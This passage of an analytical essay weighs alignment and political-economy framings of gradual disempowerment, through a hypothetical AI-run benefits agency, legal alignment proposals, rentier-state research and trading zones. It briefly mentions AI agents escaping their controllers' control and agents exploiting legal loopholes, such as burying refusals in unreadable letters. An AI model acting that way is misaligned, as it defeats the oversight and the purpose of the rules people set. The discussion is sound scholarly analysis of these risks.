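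In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia refused to let Air Canada blame its chatbot for giving a customer wrong information about refunds on bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay the customer about 800 Canadian dollars. *How to Count AIs* proposes registered corporations for AI agents, partly so that courts can find the responsible owner in harder cases.

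But owners can have strong reasons to be careful and still fail. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent millions of unintended orders and lost the firm about $440 million in 45 minutes. Knight needed a rescue within days and agreed to a takeover by the end of the year. With the firm's survival already at stake, the threat of higher damages would hardly have given its managers more reason to prevent the failure.

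Damages also deter a company only up to what it can pay. In the example, a company with 100 million in assets would pay at most 1 million a year on average, however much harm it caused, so it would still automate. Compulsory insurance could correct that, if insurers could estimate the risk. Liability would do less to prevent gradual disempowerment itself. A customer misled by a chatbot can sue, but people generally have no legal claim against a company that lawfully replaces them, or against a government that has come to need them less.

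Ownership could change the choice too. A single owner of both companies would keep people in charge, since that earns a combined profit of 16, while full automation earns 10. But a monopoly would itself concentrate power unless the public owned it. Even a public monopoly might compete with one in another country, and no court could make both countries pay.

### Is the argument about AI or about large companies?

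Much of this would apply to any large business. A drug company chooses which diseases to study, partly according to who can pay, and patients seldom have a vote. If Kasy's argument is really about corporate power, existing remedies such as competition law and trade unions might be enough, without a separate theory of the means of prediction.

Kasy can answer that AI companies learn about people who never shared their data, and have taken private control of what others put online. These practices explain why individual consent is a poor safeguard. But AI still resembles other industries in some ways, since aircraft and advanced computer chips also take enormous investment and come from a few firms.

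The argument applies to corporate power in general, which is partly a strength because governments have long experience of regulating companies. But those companies needed workers and customers. Even a monopoly railway had staff who could strike. If AI removes that dependence, lessons from regulating railways may not transfer, and a general account of corporate power would leave out this change.

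### When the state no longer needs taxpayers

If the public took over the AI companies, or taxed them heavily, and shared the proceeds, people could afford everyday goods like coffee without wages. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that this might shift the burden to the state, which would also be losing its reasons to listen to people.

Automation could reduce citizens' economic leverage over the state while increasing the state's leverage over them. In an invented example, a government spends 100 a year, of which 80 comes from taxes on people's wages and purchases and 20 from elsewhere. If a tenth of the population stops working and buying in protest, the government loses about 8. After automation, 95 comes from AI companies and 5 from people, so the same protest costs the government 0.5. The government also pays out 60 in benefits, and it could take 6 from the protesters by withholding a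 tenth of those.

Kulveit and colleagues see the same danger in asking the state to protect culture. The state could restrict AI-made propaganda, but it would then have more power over what citizens hear about it.

Alaska shows a mild version of the problem. It has no state income tax, and since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from a public fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. In 2018 voters elected a successor who promised full payments, but the legislature didn't provide them. Alaskans collectively owned the fund and had a good deal of influence, since they could change their governor, but they still couldn't rely on the income.

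### What oil states show

For decades, political scientists have studied states funded by oil. Kulveit and colleagues take the theory of the rentier state from a 1987 book by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani. Such states need their citizens' taxes less and can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. If the theory is right, public ownership of AI could make governments less responsive to their citizens.

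In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, including outside the Middle East. But comparisons between countries can mislead, since Saudi Arabia, for example, might have been a monarchy even without oil.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore followed countries over long periods, in some cases starting well before they produced any oil. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals, and in many tests they seemed to become less so. Thad Dunning's *Crude Democracy* (2008) suggests one reason. Where oil pays for public services, poor voters have less reason to tax the rich, so the rich have less to fear from democracy and may resist it less. This might not carry over to AI if the state got its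 revenue by taxing the richest AI owners, who would then have a lot to fear from democracy.

Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil began to hinder transitions to democracy only after the 1970s. They attribute the change to the many governments that nationalised their oil industries in that decade and kept money that had previously gone to foreign companies. This explanation is awkward for advocates of public ownership, because these states had taken the oil from private owners and their citizens still gained little control over it.

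The link between taxes and participation is better supported. Jonathan Weigel (2020) studied a property-tax campaign in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where officials chose at random which neighbourhoods to tax. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. People in the taxed neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with the government or submit an evaluation of it. Most of them hadn't paid, so being asked to pay seems to have mattered. The experiment shows that taxation can make citizens demand more from the government, but not that the government gave them more, or that citizens who are used to taking part would stop if their taxes fell.

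Together, these studies don't support a general rule that states ignore citizens they don't tax. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one while building a huge public oil fund, though Norwegians also still pay high taxes. The institutions a country has when the money arrives probably matter a great deal. If so, public ownership of AI would be a safer remedy in countries where citizens already control their government than in countries where they don't.

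Kasy can also reply that he wants the people affected by AI to choose its objectives, which is different from giving the companies to a ministry. Assemblies chosen by lot could decide what the systems do and how to spend the revenue. But the assemblies would still need officials, or the AI systems that had replaced officials, to carry out their decisions.

Some development economists offer another reply. They have proposed that governments pay oil revenue directly to citizens and tax part of it back, so that politicians would have to ask for the money and citizens would notice how much they were paying. A government could do the same with revenue from AI. The arrangement would last only as long as something stopped the government from keeping the money. People whose work it no longer needed couldn't stop it by threatening to strike.

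## Can one analysis use both framings?

Suppose a benefits agency dismisses most of its caseworkers and rents AI agents from a private firm to decide claims. Within a year, some people are losing money they are entitled to. An engineer finds that the agents misread certain medical letters. A political economist points out that the agency pays the firm for each claim closed, whether by a quick refusal or a careful approval. Both explanations may be true, so it would help to know how much of the harm each accounts for.

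### Dividing the loss

Let *W* be public welfare on a scale from 0 to 100, and compare three ways the agents could behave. *P* is the behaviour that would be best for the public, *O* is the behaviour that would be best for the firm that owns the agents, and *A* is what the agents actually do. The public's loss then has two parts:

$$W(P) - W(A) = [W(P) - W(O)] + [W(O) - W(A)]$$

The first bracket is the loss from conflicting interests. The public would suffer it even if the agents did exactly what the firm wanted. The second is the loss from imperfect control, which arises because the agents pursue a different objective from the one the firm chose.

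If *W(P)* is 100, *W(O)* is 70 and *W(A)* is 55, the losses are 30 and 15. Perhaps the public loses the 30 because the firm prefers to spend little time on complicated claims, and the other 15 because letters are misread, which nobody wants. Better engineering could recover the 15, but the agency would have to change the contract or the owner to recover the 30.

### When better control makes things worse

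Now suppose the firm would earn most if claimants gave up. Agents that served it perfectly would bury people in requests for documents, and *W(O)* would be only 40. The agents' actual behaviour still gives the public 55, partly because their training makes them inclined to help whoever writes to them. The calculation becomes:

$$(100 - 40) + (40 - 55) = 60 - 15 = 45$$

The total loss is the same as before, but the second bracket is now negative because imperfect control protects the public from the firm. If the firm's engineers solve what it regards as an alignment problem by making the agents follow its wishes exactly, welfare falls from 55 to 40 and claimants are worse off.

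The agency therefore has a reason to change the contract before it asks for more obedient agents. But it shouldn't rely on faulty agents as a safeguard, because these faults help the public only by luck, and other faults could have left welfare at 20.

Human staff sometimes provide similar protection by enforcing a harsh rule half-heartedly. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) warns that AI agents could detect and punish even the smallest offences, which would make unjust laws harder to resist. He expects this to give unprecedented legal power to whoever controls the agents. A company might have them enforce only the laws that suit its business, and an authoritarian government might use them to suppress dissent.

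### What the numbers leave out

The formula is true for any numbers because *W(O)* cancels out, so it can't show what would happen if the public took over. Suppose publicly controlled agents would still misread letters but give complicated claims enough time, and that this would bring welfare to 80. The table adds this case to the other two, on the assumption that the public's representatives choose well.

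| Who chooses the objective | Imperfect control | Perfect control |
|---|---|---|
| A firm whose interests partly match the public's | 55 | 70 |
| A firm whose interests conflict sharply with the public's | 55 | 40 |
| The public | 80 | 100 |

Starting from the first row, changing only who chooses gains 25, and improving only the control gains 15. Doing both gains 45, which is 5 more than the sum of the separate gains, because improving control gains more once the agents have a better objective. This interaction means the loss can't be divided into a fixed share for each side.

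*W* is also open to dispute, because it depends on how much weight each person's wishes get. If the wishes of claimants who need a fast decision get a lot of weight, the public's loss from the firm's preferred behaviour might be 5 instead of 30, even though the agents and the contract are the same.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that for sufficiently complex aims, nobody can measure the degree of misalignment even in principle. If developers could reliably measure the gap between a system's training score and what people want, they could use that measure to build a better score. This is a good reason to distrust any single figure for *W*. But the agency could still have people recheck a sample of refusals and count the wrongful ones, which would reveal part of the loss.

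The most serious omission is time. In the first year, the agency still employs experienced caseworkers and could cancel the contract, so the firm has reason to treat claimants decently, and *W(O)* is 70. Five years later, the caseworkers have retired or found other jobs, and only the firm's software can read the records. *W(O)* could then fall to 40 with the same owner and the same technology. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one party exploits another that has come to depend on it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar change across a whole society.

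The agents may meanwhile improve, raising *W(A)* from 55 to 75. The public is better off on this measure, though the agency can no longer choose anything else. *W* could include the ability to leave, but people would then have to agree on what that ability is worth.

### Law as the target

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) propose an answer to the question of whose aims an AI system should serve. The seventeen lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists want developers to design systems that follow the law, and they describe three ways to use it.

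In the simplest approach, a system follows the rules that would bind a person doing the same job. If caseworkers must give reasons for a refusal and tell people how to appeal, the agents must too, even though the firm would earn more if they didn't. Developers can also borrow lawyers' methods of interpretation. An agent told vaguely to "protect public money" could look at how people settled earlier cases and consider the instruction's purpose. Finally, developers can model agents on legal relationships. An employee acting for her employer must stay within her authority and sometimes has to ask what the employer meant, and a developer could build an agent that does the same.

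Kolt and colleagues draw on the power framing when they ask who decides. They object that companies write the specifications for their models with little public input, and prefer rules from elected legislatures and open courts. Most of the proposal's methods come from engineering, including changes to training data, filters that block unlawful actions, and tests of whether an agent breaks the law while doing a task. They also want public institutions to require such tests, and insist that legal alignment can't replace regulation or a company's liability for harm.

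In the benefits case, let *L* be the most profitable behaviour that the law allows. If *W(L)* is 85, agents that obey the law reduce the loss due to conflicting interests from 30 to 15. The remaining 15 comes from things the firm can legally do, such as leaving complicated claims until last. Kolt and colleagues accept this limit and call legal alignment a lower bound, necessary but not sufficient.

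The law may also be part of the problem. Kolt and colleagues ask whether an AI system should uphold a tax law that harms a minority too weak to change it. They think a well-designed system must refuse to follow laws that support slavery or genocide, but they find cases of ordinary inequality harder. An AI system that chose which laws to obey would also be dangerous. As one response, they consider aligning systems with international human rights where national law violates those rights.

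This difficulty matters for the power framing because, as Pistor and Kapczynski showed, law helped give companies control of data. An agent that respected every trade secret and contract would help preserve that control. Legal alignment lets both sides keep their own vocabulary, but a critic who wants to change who owns AI would still have to persuade a legislature.

Hernandez Delgado (2025) raises a more technical objection in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a response to an earlier proposal by a group including Cullen O'Keefe, who later worked on the paper about legal alignment. An agent that follows only the letter of the law will look for loopholes. The benefits agents might, for example, give the legally required reasons for every refusal in a 40-page letter that nobody can follow. An agent that follows the spirit of the law has to work out what a rule is for, and Hernandez Delgado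 argues that this requires the same contested moral judgement that developers had hoped to avoid by choosing law.

Her argument seriously weakens the claim that law is an easier target than human values. It does less to weaken the claim that law is a more legitimate target, since judges also disagree about what statutes are for. Claimants can at least appeal a judge's reading to a higher court.

Even agents that obeyed the law perfectly could cause trouble, because legislatures write most laws expecting them to be enforced only partly. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that keeps to the speed limit during a medical emergency. Similarly, a caseworker might accept a form that arrives two days late, but agents that rejected every late form would make the system harsher without any change in the law.

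### When AI helps to write the law

Legal alignment depends on people continuing to make the law. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt expects AI agents to take on three roles in the legal system. As subjects of law, they comply with it or break it, whether or not a court could hold them responsible. As consumers, they use contracts and perhaps courts to get things done. As producers and enforcers, they draft, interpret and carry out legislation.

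The last role makes legal alignment circular, because AI systems would be following rules that AI systems had helped to write. Kolt points to the "constitution" that guides Anthropic's Claude models, whose listed authors are five employees and several Claude models. The models often supplied the first draft. A company's document for its own product is weak evidence about statutes, but Claude got a part in writing its own rules because the company invited it, not because anyone outwitted the company.

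Kolt uses the term "legal disempowerment" for the danger that people will lose the ability to take part in the legal system, and he quotes Kulveit and colleagues on how law could become incomprehensible to humans. Rules might change faster than anybody could learn them, or demand precautions no human could take. They might also adapt to each person in real time, leaving no general public rule to challenge.

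None of this requires superintelligence. Suppose the benefits agency's software revises a 900-page rulebook every week. Even an excellent lawyer might not know which rule applied on the day the agency refused a client's claim. The agents might still be applying every rule correctly, in which case a compliance audit would find nothing wrong.

Kolt combines the framings more evenly than most. He worries about companies and governments that control AI agents, and also about agents that escape their control. He compares these agents with corporations, which gained legal recognition and then used their power to shape the law. He therefore thinks that giving AI agents property and contract rights, as Salib and Goldstein recommend, could backfire. Salib and Goldstein argue that such rights would encourage peaceful and productive dealings between people and machines.

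His remedies are less developed than his diagnosis. He says researchers must find out how to protect human agency, but he doesn't say which powers people should keep or who should make sure they keep them. A legislature could start modestly, for example by requiring that a person be able to read and explain any benefit rule before it takes effect. That would slow the agency down, and Kulveit and colleagues would expect rival agencies or governments to press for an exception.

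### Is power a lack of information?

LaCroix looks for a common vocabulary in economics. A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, whose actions may not serve the principal's interests. In the standard theory, a principal who could see and prove everything could usually write a contract that made the agent behave well, even if the two wanted different things.

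Economists distinguish three ways the principal may lack information, and all three affect the benefits agency. It couldn't tell before signing how good the AI agents were. It can't watch how they reach each decision. And even when it suspects a refusal was wrong, it may not be able to prove it in court.

LaCroix applies the theory to AI by treating the system as the agent, and describes misalignment along three axes: objectives (how well the system's formal goal captures what its principals want), information (how well they can see and check what it does), and principals (whose interests count). A change that helps on one axis may do harm on another. For instance, if the benefits agency lets claimants help set the goal, their differing wishes may make it harder to specify.

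The principals axis corresponds roughly to the first bracket in the formula, and the other two axes to the second. But LaCroix divides people unusually, into "shareholders", who build, profit from, use or regulate a system, and "stakeholders", whom it affects. The agency and the firm would both be shareholders, though their interests conflict under the contract. Anyone using this division would also need to examine conflicts among shareholders.

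LaCroix replies to Gabriel and Keeling that a fair process for choosing an objective would help only on the principals axis. The objective could still be badly specified, and people might still be unable to check the result.

LaCroix comes closest to absorbing one framing into the other in a passage about inequality. Companies know how their systems work and the people they affect usually don't, a gap LaCroix describes as an expression of power. LaCroix then recommends "reframing power as informational asymmetry" so that alignment researchers can discuss it in their own terms.

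The benefits case suggests that this translation loses something. Suppose the firm publishes its code, its contract and the reasons for every decision. A claimant now knows why the agents refused her, but she still needs the money by Friday and has no other agency to go to. Information gives her power only if somebody can act on her complaint. The paper's remedies are broader than its definition, since they include democratic oversight and the authority to contest a system's use. An alignment researcher who adopted the definition without those remedies could make a system fully transparent and conclude that the political problem was solved.

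### Working together without agreeing

Engineers and political economists may not need a shared vocabulary for the whole problem. The historian of physics Peter Galison took the idea of a trading zone from studies of trade between cultures. In a trading zone, two groups can agree on how much of one thing to exchange for another while disagreeing about what either thing means. They may develop a pidgin, a simplified language that covers little beyond the trade. With continued use, it can grow into a creole, a full language that children learn from birth.

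In *Trading Zone*, Galison argues that science is disunified and that this makes it stronger and more stable, the opposite of what many earlier philosophers had assumed. He says theorists, experimenters and instrument-makers each have their own traditions, which change at different times, so when theorists abandon an idea, the instruments and the skills to use them usually survive.

The best-known case is the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, where physicists and radio engineers developed radar during the Second World War. The physicists were used to electromagnetic theory and the engineers to circuits. They worked out simplified methods of calculation that both could use, and by the end of the war these had become a separate field, microwave physics. In *Large-scale innovative projects as temporary trading zones*, Lenfle and Söderlund use the same laboratory to argue that large projects involving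 many disciplines practically have to create such an in-between language.

Everyone at the laboratory wanted a working radar set, and a government at war was paying. But the firm and the claimants in the benefits case want different results, so a common way of calculating wouldn't be enough to settle their dispute. A trading language also doesn't treat both groups equally. The physicists, who had more power, supplied much of the laboratory's vocabulary, while the engineers supplied rules for combining it. The word "alignment" may be similar. Computer scientists made it the usual word for the problem, and even Kasy now uses it to describe what he wants.

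In *Trading with the Enemy*, Galison recommends pressing objections to the trading zone concept to clarify its limits. One objection is that physicists and engineers share too much education and culture to be compared closely with foreign peoples. Alignment researchers and political economists share less, so the comparison may suit them better, but they may also find it harder to start trading.

The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer studied how people at Berkeley's Museum of Vertebrate Zoology cooperated in the early twentieth century. According to *Boundary Objects*, a university guide to their work, these people included the museum's director, its main patron, university administrators, and the amateur collectors and trappers who supplied specimens. They had different concerns. The director, for example, wanted evidence about how animals adapt to their surroundings,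 while a trapper might mainly want to be paid.

Star and Griesemer, in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, call the things that connected these people boundary objects. Such an object is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, but stable enough for all of them to recognise it as the same thing. They distinguish four types:

- **Repositories** are ordered collections, such as the museum's specimens, from which each group can take what it needs.
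- **Ideal types** are simplified descriptions, such as a diagram, that fit no single case exactly.
- **Coincident boundaries** are shared outlines with different contents. Collectors and biologists both used maps of California, but marked different things on them.
- **Standardised forms** allow people in different places to record the same information. Trappers could fill them in without knowing the biologists' theories.

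The word "alignment" is flexible, but that alone doesn't make it a boundary object. Star returned to the concept in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière ! Réflexions sur l'origine d'un concept* (2010) and complained that most people who used it had concentrated on the different meanings an object can have. They had paid less attention to how groups organise work around the object, and to how people move between a vague common version and precise local ones.

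A record of every decision at the benefits agency would be a better candidate. For each decision, it could list the claim, the rule the agents applied, the outcome, and whether a person later overturned it. An engineer could search the record for misread letters, a lawyer could use it in appeals, and a trade union could use it to show how many decisions nobody had checked. They could all agree on what the record should contain even if they disagreed about who should own the agents. But the firm would also have to agree, or a law would have to compel it.

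### Would mixed teams see more?

Some researchers want cooperation to go beyond shared records. Roytburg and Miller, who found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly write papers within their own field, propose three remedies. The first is shared benchmarks. A benchmark might test both whether a model resists attempts to bypass its restrictions and whether it treats different groups of people fairly, so researchers would have to face any trade-off between the two.

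The second is to hold joint conference sessions, workshops and events for doctoral students. Technical and social scientists would have to write the papers together, and panels from both sides would review them. The third is to combine methods. Ethics researchers could use safety researchers' techniques for examining the inside of a model to audit it for bias. They could also help safety researchers decide which human values a system should follow by involving the public in its design.

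Roytburg and Miller don't test these proposals. A shared benchmark for the benefits agents could detect unfair refusals, but it couldn't show whether the agency can still leave its contract. Somebody would also have to set the pass mark. Compulsory co-authorship might produce real collaboration, or just papers with a social scientist's name added at the end.

In a study of 19 teams outside this field, Kristina Dahlin, Laurie Weingart and Pamela Hinds (2005) found that those with more varied educational backgrounds used a wider range of information, and used it in more depth, but were worse at integrating it. Using more information isn't quite the same as framing a problem more widely, but a team can hardly consider a cause that no member raises.

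Members may also keep what they know to themselves. In a 1985 experiment, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of students to choose the best of several candidates for student president. Most groups succeeded when every member had all the facts, but few did when the facts that favoured the best candidate were divided among the members, because people mostly discussed what everybody already knew. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) reviewed 65 studies of this kind and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the right answer than fully informed groups.

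A team of engineers and political economists is in a similar position. The engineer may know that the benefits agents fail on handwritten letters, and the economist that the contract has no exit clause, yet they may spend the meeting discussing a newspaper story both have read. In later experiments, Stewart and Stasser found that when members knew who was expert in what, groups brought up more of the facts that only some of them had. This favours teams whose members keep their specialities over teams in which everyone learns a little of everything. How an organiser puts the question also matters, as it did for the managers Beyer and colleagues studied.

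These experiments had a right answer or a common task, which the dispute over disempowerment often lacks. A conference could test the reviewing proposal more directly. For a year, it could send each paper on disempowerment to both a mixed panel and a single-field panel, and ask each panel to list what the paper had left out. If the mixed panels' lists covered no more causes than the single-field panels' lists, the organisers could use single-field panels.
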